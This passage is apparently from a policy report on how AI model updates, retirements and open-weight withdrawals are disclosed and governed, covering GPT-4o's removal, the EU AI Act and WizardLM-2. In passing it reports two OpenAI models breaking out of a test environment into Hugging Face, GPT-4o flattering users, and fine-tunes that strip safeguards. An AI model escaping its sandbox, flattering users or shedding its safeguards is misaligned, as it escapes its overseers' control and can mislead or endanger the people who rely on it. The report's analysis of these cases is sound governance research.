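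The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's own later changes belong to the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. This benefits the public because the developer's duties continue through every update, but it also means the computing test never flags a developer's update for fresh scrutiny. Computing power would be a poor guide anyway, since the edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" required no training.

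A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter submit a Model Report, which describes how they intend the model to behave and includes its system prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they submit the report before release and must update it as risks evolve. The research organization GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes checking whether a company has left out the prompt for any of its products, and whether the prompts it submitted resemble those that outsiders have extracted. The extracted prompts would then help a regulator catch a false report. A company might not update its report for a small edit that it considered harmless, as Anthropic considered the 25-word limit.

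The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand documents and access to a model. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's official text of the Act, also lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk to the EU. It can fine a provider that ignores any of these requests.

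The Commission can start with a dialogue, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce such a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. OpenAI and xAI were under no such obligation to keep the promises they made after the failures of 2025.

The EU's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Gao also describes new complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on models, and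 whistleblowers. These businesses may be the best placed to report a silent update, because they have a right to current documentation and a strong reason to notice when it's wrong.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law has no numerical test for "substantially modified", so a company has room to decide that an update doesn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but this requirement doesn't cover ordinary prompt edits.

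A company could meet much of the European code and the Californian law with one set of records. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, draws on both and has a section on updating model reports.

### Three disclosure triggers, applied to two changes

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

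- A component trigger applies when a company changes something around the model, such as its system prompt, classifiers or router. The company must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.
- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The company must update its documentation.
- A capability trigger applies when benchmark scores or refusals in a safety test change by more than a set amount, or when the model gains a dangerous ability. The company must evaluate it again in full.

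The table applies them to the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 and to OpenAI's October 2025 retraining for conversations with people in distress. The proposal's thresholds are only illustrative, so some of the results are uncertain.

| Trigger | Length limit in Claude Code | OpenAI's retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Yes, the system prompt changed | Only because OpenAI also changed its routing |
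| Drift | Probably, since the limit was meant to shorten answers | Almost certainly |
| Capability | Depends on the threshold, since one evaluation fell by 3 percent | Yes, unacceptable answers about psychosis and mania fell from 73 to 8 percent |

For Claude Code, the component trigger would have been the most useful. Anthropic's tests had shown no decline before release, so a rule based on those results would not have required disclosure. If customers had been able to read the new line and its date, those whose results got worse after April 16 would have had an obvious possible cause to consider. The deadline also matters. Anthropic removed the line after four days, so a one-week limit would have allowed it to publish the entry after the problem was over. A 72-hour limit, as in New York's rule for incidents, would have given customers the text by April 19.

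The proposal's list of components doesn't include the weights, so a company that retrains a model has to disclose the change only if its effects pass one of the other two thresholds. OpenAI's update would have passed easily, but a company could make a smaller one under the same model name without telling anyone. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap.

OpenAI's update was also a large improvement, and this system would require a full evaluation for large improvements as well as large declines. That could discourage companies from making repairs. A stronger objection is that some fixes can't wait for review. When GPT-4o was praising a user for stopping their medication, OpenAI was right to edit the prompt that night.

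The component trigger allows this, because the company can make the change first and disclose it afterwards. Disclosure can also be quick. When xAI edited Grok 4's instructions in July 2025 to stop it from looking up Musk's views, it put the new text on GitHub and announced the fix at the same time. Test results take longer, so a practical rule might allow three days for the log entry and a month for a new evaluation. OpenAI would have met those deadlines in October 2025. After a rollback, the company could rely on the earlier version's test results if the rest of the system had not changed.

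Some details should stay private, since publishing a filter's exact rules could help attackers get around it. The AI Futures Project would let companies redact dangerous passages if they explained why and gave the public a reason to trust the redaction, such as a review by outside experts. A company can also describe a filter's effects without revealing its rules, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5.

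Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies might tune their models to behave consistently on the test prompts while changing elsewhere. They suggest replacing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones. Those outsiders would need permission to test, so the proposal also includes a safe harbor that would legally protect benchmarking in the public interest. Researchers could qualify by publishing their methods, having no commercial aim and notifying the provider within a set period. Letting them give notice after testing would be better, because a provider that knew which requests were tests could answer them with a different version of the model.

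## What happens to users when a model is changed or withdrawn

Even a change that a provider has carefully tested, announced and recorded can harm people who relied on the old behavior. A new model may be better on average but worse at what a particular person used it for. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT twice, in August 2025 without notice and in February 2026 with 15 days' notice.

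### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) reports that accounts lost GPT-4o and seven other models as soon as they received GPT-5, and that old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models that had left many of them on a year-old default.

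Users protested immediately. The next day Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it again. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him admitting that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake".

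On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had improved in the areas people had complained about, such as personality and creative work. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1 percent of that is 700,000 people. OpenAI didn't say whether its figure included free users, who had not regained access to GPT-4o. If it did, the share among people who could choose the model was higher.

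Fifteen days is hardly plenty of notice, and the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Business and education customers had longer and could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Consumers who moved to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had shaped partly in response to their complaints, lost that model too on March 11. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to stop turning "upgrade" into "replacement".

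The API had a different schedule from ChatGPT, and some papers confuse the two. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was making no changes to the API "at this time". Only the alias chatgpt-4o-latest left the API that February, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* had reported about three months earlier. Two dated snapshots of GPT-4o remain available until January 14, 2027. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, incorrectly write that OpenAI was ending API access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

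Losing the alias still mattered to people who wanted the model they knew from ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI said that the alias offered ChatGPT's updated GPT-4o and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI never did this and that the newest snapshot dates from November 2024. A developer who had built an app with long-term memory asked OpenAI in another forum post, *GPT4o*, to preserve the latest version because the 2024 snapshots were "clearly not the same".

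### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and agreed on a set of codes. About 13 percent of the posts expressed instrumental dependence, for example because the user had built a creative business around how the model worked. About 27 percent expressed relational attachment. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 6 percent expressed both, and more than half fit none of the codes.

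Lai also asked why private disappointment became a public campaign. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This fits the idea that people resented having no say. But 31 posts is a small sample, and calling a change "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights.

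The reaction differed between languages. For *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), Naito collected 150 posts from August 8 and 9, more than 90 percent from X. Attachment appeared in 78.4 percent of the Japanese posts (58 of 74) and 38.2 percent of the English ones (29 of 76). The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. His coding rules may explain part of the gap, because he put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and the posts whose emotional tone was hard to judge were more often Japanese. The second coder was GPT-5, the model many of the posts complained about.

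Wu's much larger study, from August 2026, covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 through March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, so the two weeks' notice did not prevent a second wave of protest. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by the reasons and demands they contained, and a post could have more than one of each.

| Reasons, in the 22,879 posts that gave one | Share | Demands, in the 27,560 posts that made one | Share |
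|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or an ongoing relationship | 37% | Explanations and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% | Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Users' rights | 29% | An end to routing and other interventions | 21% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | More control over which model they use | 20% |
| Wider social values | 25% | Compensation or other redress | 1% |

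These percentages are provisional. So far one person has independently checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, and nobody has done the same for the demands.

All three samples consist of people who chose to post about the change. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. Even Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly users of ChatGPT. The 27 percent in Lai's study is therefore not the share of GPT-4o's users who were attached to it, and none of the three studies can show how many people preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the difference. Lai adds that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger. The posts are good evidence of the kinds of loss people felt, but measuring how common those losses were would require surveying a random sample of GPT-4o's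 former users, which only OpenAI could easily do.

### Distress after a change

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm when a company altered or ended people's access to an AI companion. They compiled 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026, including the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the model's removal in August 2025. For 19 of the cases, they compared posts in the product's Reddit communities from the 90 days before the change with posts from the 14 days after it began. They used three unrelated communities, such as one about movies, to account for wider trends.

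When a change began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 percent on average, compared with about 12 percent for suicidal thoughts and 6 percent for stress. These are modest increases. If 2 percent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2 percent would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is also uncertain enough that there may have been no increase.

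How a company handled the change seemed to matter. The odds of a post expressing loneliness rose by about 49 percent more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version, than when it gave some. Advance notice by itself had no clear immediate effect. With only 19 cases, this doesn't rule out a benefit, and the researchers cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's feelings of loss.

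These results describe the language of online communities, and the researchers don't treat them as measures of anyone's mental health. A change may bring upset people to a forum they rarely visit, which would raise the averages even if no regular member felt worse. The software also classified posts by their wording, so it could misclassify a post begging a company not to "kill" a model as a post about suicide.

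### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this by giving the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot, each with ten messages from the user. They ran each conversation five times with each model, and another AI model scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

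| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The researchers were most concerned by a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the danger fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

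The study is weaker evidence about what ChatGPT's users lost. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and subscribers who missed GPT-4o were mostly comparing it with larger ones. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o can behave quite differently in the API than in the app, and the researchers used the API. They list the older model only as GPT-4o, so they probably tested a 2024 snapshot. No human raters checked the scores, and the scoring system is a product of the first author's company.

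The protesters may also have meant something else by empathy. The scoring measured how well a model recognized and validated feelings, which all three did well. It did not separately measure humor, warmth of style or familiarity. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable movement. Their explanation is that fewer people used o4-mini for conversation, which is plausible but untested.

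### What users' preferences can show

The behavior people missed resembled what OpenAI had been trying to remove. Protesters praised GPT-4o for supporting them without judgment, and a model that endorses a bad plan can seem supportive in the same way. The April rollback had withdrawn only the most sycophantic version. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

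User preference is therefore weak evidence that the change was wrong. Users would have complained if GPT-5 had lost some of GPT-4o's genuine kindness, but many would also have complained if it had lost only harmful flattery, because people tend to prefer sycophantic answers, as Cheng and colleagues found.

Users' attachment to a model is not a good reason to dismiss their complaints. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Some critics go further and treat users' attachment as a sign that the model was manipulating them. That reasoning would let a company ignore anyone who liked its product very much. Some complaints, such as a claim that GPT-5 contradicts itself or follows a long story less well, can be tested without relying on the user's feelings.

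Complaints about how OpenAI removed the model can also be right even if the new one is better. Willison relays a point Casey Fiesler, a professor, made on TikTok, that a chatbot should perhaps be more careful about giving relationship advice, but someone who already relies on it for that can be hurt when it stops without warning. Half of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues studied had a safety or legal reason, so companies will often face this problem when they are trying to protect people.

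### Products and research that need fixed behavior

Developers write prompts around a model's behavior and build software that relies on its answers having a certain form. A dated snapshot lets them keep a product stable while they test the model's replacement. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching, which is possible only while both are available.

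Comparing a model alias with a dated snapshot can reveal faults that matter to only some customers. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer compared the alias gpt-realtime-mini with its October 2025 snapshot and reported that voice agents had become worse in languages other than English. Another developer there feared that retiring an image model would spoil a game's visual identity.

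Notice periods vary widely, even for the same model:

| Model and service | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4.5 Preview in the API | July 2025 | About 3 months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after its return | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.1 in GitHub Copilot | June 1, 2026 | 25 days |
| GPT-5 in the API | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

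Three months' notice can feel short even when a company keeps to its schedule. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* describes developers' dismay at a reminder of a shutdown OpenAI had announced in April 2025. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three months is also half the notice OpenAI normally promises, and its deprecation schedule gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period.

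People who use a model through another company's product may get less time to switch than the developer's direct customers. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of Copilot, its coding assistant, 25 days to move to another model. OpenAI's own API customers can use GPT-4.1 for seven months longer.

When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that businesses have fine-tuned on their own examples. Versions built on GPT-4o will stop working on January 14, 2027. On January 6, OpenAI will stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform, so a business that waits until the last week can't train a replacement there.

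A shutdown can make a research result impossible to reproduce. GPT-4o mini, which sorted the posts in Wu's study, is due to leave the API on the same day as GPT-4o. After that, other researchers will still be able to check its labels against the posts, but they won't be able to rerun the sorting or put new questions to the GPT-4o snapshots. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived answers from a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, presumably because nobody could generate them anymore. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few academics are likely to have the budget.

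Undocumented changes to a model still in service make users' reactions harder to interpret. Naito limited his study to 48 hours because OpenAI was updating GPT-5 without documenting every change. If opinions had shifted over several weeks, he could not have told whether this was because people had got used to the model or because the model had changed.

### The case against keeping old versions

Platformer argues that companies should give people at least several months to leave an old model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm, and should look for ways to keep it available for longer. But an old model keeps its faults, and Naito warns that companies may keep models with known safety weaknesses because they fear a backlash. The people who stay may also be those whom the faults affect most. A lonely retiree who becomes dependent on the chatbot, as in one of Keeman and Keeman's conversations,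 would have a strong reason to ask for GPT-4o back. In that conversation, GPT-4o's score for noticing the danger fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10.

Old models also cost money to keep available, because they occupy processors that could run newer ones and staff have to keep monitoring them. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he limited GPT-4.5 to the most expensive personal plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs".

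A company can keep an old model but restrict its use. From September 2025, ChatGPT could route a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This reduced the danger of keeping GPT-4o, but it took the model away during the conversations that some users valued most. In Wu's study, a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed routing or similar interventions.

How much notice users should get depends on why the model is being withdrawn. If it endangers people, the company should withdraw it quickly and help users with the loss afterwards. If the successor is merely better or cheaper, keeping both models available for a few months does little harm and gives users time to compare them and save what they need. OpenAI cited low use and better successors when it retired GPT-4o. Unless it also thought the model was too dangerous to keep, it could have let consumers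 use it until April 3, when its business customers lost it. If it did think so, it should not have left the model in the API, where customers can use it until January 2027.

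## Open-weight copies after a fault is found

OpenAI could take GPT-4o away from everyone who used it in ChatGPT because those users never had its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with the release of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company had no way to reverse. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

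Once someone downloads a model, the developer loses the controls it would have over a hosted one, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. The new owner can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

### What a developer can still do

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model has four main options, none of which changes copies that others have already downloaded.

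| Action | Whom it helps | What it leaves in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official copy | People who would have downloaded it later | Downloaded files and re-uploads |
| Publish a corrected version | New users, and owners who choose to update | Old files that nobody replaces |
| Warn users | Owners who see the warning and care | Copies whose owners missed it or want the fault |
| Ask hosting companies to switch | All customers of the hosts that agree | Private copies, and hosts that refuse |

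Deleting the official copy of a model works better for some faults than for others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. Deletion should help if a model invents facts about people, since much of the harm comes from ordinary users who believe what it says. If a model can help someone build a weapon, deletion will hardly slow the few determined people who pose the danger.

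Warnings are hard to deliver because the developer has no list of who has copies. Many people also use modified versions under other names. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30 percent of models on Hugging Face name the model they came from. Someone using a model without this information may not realize that a warning about the original applies to them.

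Developers therefore have more reason to look for faults before release. Casper and colleagues suggest staged deployment, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. They also discuss removing dangerous material from the training data, since anyone with the weights can switch off a filter that runs beside the model. Some studies have greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats this way, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

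### WizardLM-2, withdrawn within hours

On April 15, 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models. They made the largest by further training Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later.

The team apologized on X on April 16, in a post that Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. The team said that it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new process, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. It said it was now completing the test. According to a report by The Information, quoted on Slashdot, Microsoft required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before anyone published a model.

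By then, several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Links to copies also circulated in the project's Discord channel.

Even a very fast withdrawal of a popular model is likely to fail, because a single person can re-upload it. Suppose 300 people download a model before its maker deletes it, and each has a 1 percent chance of sharing it again. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

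OctoAI, a hosting company, had begun serving WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. The company then commissioned a toxicity test from Vijil, a firm that evaluates AI systems. Vijil sent the model 9,900 prompts in nine categories, such as insults and threats, and used another model to judge the replies. OctoAI published these overall scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Published score | Average of the nine category scores |
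|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 98.33 | 98.33 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, the base model | 89.46 | 89.46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, a smaller assistant | 92.93 | 98.49 |

The last published score appears to be a mistake, since the other two are simple averages of the category results. By the recalculated score, WizardLM-2 was about as safe as an ordinary assistant of the time and much safer than the base model. It did slightly worse on adversarial attacks, failing 2 of 50 prompts, while the other two models failed none.

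OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had an interest in a good result. The test also measured only toxic language, not dangerous skills. Still, the result suggests Microsoft's failed withdrawal did little harm. The people who re-uploaded the model could not have known this, and could have spread a much worse one just as easily.

WizardLM-2 remained in use for years after Microsoft deleted it. One re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in a single month in mid-2026. In February 2026, almost two years after the deletion, the testing project NC Bench (2026) accessed the model through the host Novita. It gave the model a story and asked it to find contradictions with a set of background notes. There were none, but the model reported some.

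### Gemma's removal from AI Studio

In October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn said that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had generated a false sexual assault allegation against her, with links to fake news articles as support. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not to answer factual questions (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*).

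On October 31, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models. Google said it wanted to prevent confusion because non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. VentureBeat noted that the model remained available through the API. Developers could also keep using the weights they had downloaded.

The removal made Gemma harder to access for people who might mistake it for a reference work, but it didn't make the model any less likely to invent an accusation.

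In a letter that November, Blackburn wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained" (quoted in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, 2025). She also said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that figure probably counts downloads rather than people, and one developer can download the model many times.

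She was right about the copies, but her demand that Google shut its models down until it could control them would not have reached those copies either. Her stronger argument was a comparison with Gemini, Google's main hosted model, which did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the fault. The comparison doesn't prove that the same fix was available for Gemma, because Google can surround a hosted model with search and filters, which Gemma's users could leave out. But Google could have trained Gemma to be more careful with questions about crimes by named people, and every download would have included that training.

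### Mage-Flow and its mirror

Microsoft withdrew another open-weight model in 2026, a small system for making and editing images called Mage-Flow. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) described the model's six versions on July 22. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow*, an unofficial copy on Hugging Face, reports that Microsoft has since removed the official copy of the main text-to-image version. M-vdBerg had saved the files around the end of July.

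M-vdBerg gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether Microsoft had found a fault. Microsoft released the model under the MIT license, which lets anyone redistribute it, though M-vdBerg offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks. Microsoft had said that the models were for research only and needed human oversight. M-vdBerg repeats this restriction but has added no safety review and can't enforce it.

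The mirror comes with SHA-256 hashes, so a downloader can confirm that the files match M-vdBerg's. To confirm that they also match Microsoft's, a downloader would need a hash that Microsoft published or that someone else recorded before the removal. The space M-vdBerg left for the identifier of Microsoft's original version still contains placeholder text.

### Keeping a fixed version

An owner who stores the original files and their hashes doesn't have to trust a mirror. The developer can't alter those files without the owner's knowledge, and the owner can rerun an experiment on them years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers using open-weight models to record when and where they downloaded the model and, if possible, to keep a copy, because the public version may change or disappear.

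The name of an open-weight model does not identify its version. In early 2025, Microsoft corrected some of the files that accompany its Phi-4 model but kept the same name and location on Hugging Face. Two researchers who used "Phi-4" that winter could therefore have had different files, and software that automatically downloaded the latest files could have used different ones from one run to the next.

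### Repairs by people outside the company

Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning models, found those Phi-4 faults, not Microsoft. It reported four bugs on January 10 and published repaired copies (Unsloth, 2025). The bugs were in the tokenizer settings and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model expects.

One setting named the wrong marker for the end of an answer, so software could miss the model's stop signal and print stray symbols. Willison wrote in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that this explained the odd endings he had seen in his experiments. The settings also used the same marker to end a text and to pad short training examples to a standard length. Fine-tuning normally ignores padding, so it would also ignore the end marker, and the model might never learn to stop.

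Unsloth offered fairly informal evidence that the repairs worked, citing users' reports and a public leaderboard on which its version matched or beat Microsoft's. But Microsoft later adopted the tokenizer corrections, which is good evidence that the bugs were real. The repairs made the model more reliable without strengthening or weakening its safeguards.

Outsiders have also changed what models will discuss. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes this to post-training under state constraints and describes groups that altered the behavior without training a new model from scratch. One method is to find and remove the parts of the weights most closely associated with censorship.

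Microsoft used more conventional post-training. It trained its version, described in *MAI-DS-R1*, on about 350,000 examples in several languages on subjects with reported biases, and another 110,000 on safety and when to refuse. It then tested the model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 blocked, and on 320 harmful requests.

According to Microsoft, the new model answered 99.3 percent of the prompts on blocked subjects, reasoned about as well as R1, and produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1-1776, another retrained version from the search company Perplexity. If these results are right, Microsoft both removed political restrictions and strengthened the safeguards. Microsoft designed and ran the tests itself, but anyone with enough computing power can download all three models and check the results.

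Other people use the same freedom to make models more dangerous. Casper and colleagues write that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, which would include those Microsoft added to R1, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive.

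### Open-weight models on other companies' machines

Many people who use open-weight models never download one. WizardLM-2 8x22B has 141 billion parameters, which take up 282 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. People usually access models of this size through a hosting company, which can patch, replace or withdraw them for all its customers at once.

A host's customers therefore depend on its decisions, much as OpenAI's customers depend on OpenAI. OctoAI offered WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep updating the model behind that name to the best version available. Hosts also ran WizardLM-2 differently. Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) lists it at 8-bit precision with a context limit of about 32,000 tokens, while OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives a limit of 66,000. Most of the suspected changes that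 Chauvin's team detected on commercial APIs affected open-weight models.

A host can also stop serving a model while its weights are still available. In *HF Inference API Error on Image Classification Models*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, a user found that the site's own hosting service had dropped several popular models from Apple, Microsoft and Facebook, and could find no announcement. People who had downloaded those models could still run them, but software that relied on the service stopped working.

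Sometimes a provider changes only the terms of access to a model. In *Accidental change?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Google had cut its hosted Gemma service from unlimited tokens per minute to 16,000. One said that agents with several tools could use a million. Google marked a request to reverse the change as "Won't Fix". The weights had not changed, but some users could no longer do their work through Google's service.

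This dependence helps when a model is faulty. A developer could contact a few dozen hosts and, if they agreed to switch versions, correct the model for many people within days. A government recall would presumably rely on hosts too, since officials could not find every private copy.

A host can keep a model that its developer has withdrawn if the license allows it. The copy of WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face carries the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. According to OpenRouter, hosts on its marketplace served the model until November 18, 2026, 31 months after Microsoft deleted it. OpenRouter doesn't explain why they stopped.

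OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no host has offered Microsoft's retrained version of R1 on the same marketplace since December 12, 2025, less than eight months after its release. Microsoft had retrained it partly for safety, but it disappeared much sooner than the model without an approved safety test. Hosts generally offer what customers will pay for, and a repaired model has to compete with newer ones.

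### How quickly users switch

Users of a hosted model have to switch when the provider shuts it down. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, cites one company that had to rewrite its prompts after two such shutdowns. The work was unwelcome, but the shutdown dates forced the company to switch.

Owners of open-weight copies have no deadline for installing a correction, and there is still little public data on how many install one or how long they take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that developers can't guarantee users will adopt their updates.

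In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a Phi-4 user complained that Microsoft had taken almost a month to apply corrections that Unsloth had publicized widely. The user wrote that many people already had the faulty version by then and "will probably never update it". This was one person's guess, but it is plausible because demand for a new model is often highest in its first weeks.

Modified versions can take even longer to correct. A version of Phi-4 with its refusals removed was published as a separate model and did not receive Microsoft's corrections automatically. A user had to ask for them in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*. The maintainers applied them but said they had not yet had a chance to verify the result.

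Download counts are a poor measure of use. Microsoft's version of R1 had 284 downloads in a month, far fewer than the re-uploaded WizardLM-2, but it is almost five times as large, so fewer people can run it. A person who downloads a correction may keep using the old file in another program, and a company can serve thousands of customers from one download. Hugging Face doesn't count downloads of the Mage-Flow mirror. Hosts could provide better figures, since they know which version they serve and when they changed it, but these would exclude private copies.

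## Comparing hosted revision with permanent copies

A company can correct a hosted model for everyone within days, but people who run their own copies may take months to install the correction or never install it. An invented example can show how much this difference matters and when it favors permanent copies instead. The example measures exposure in person-days, so one person using a faulty model for ten days counts the same as ten people using it for one day.

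### Exposure to a fault present at release

Suppose a million people use a model with a fault, and the developer takes five days to find the fault and prepare a fix. If the model is hosted, the developer applies the fix to everyone at once, so the total exposure is 1,000,000 users × 5 days = 5 million person-days. A rollback that reached users at a steady pace over 24 hours would add half a million person-days.

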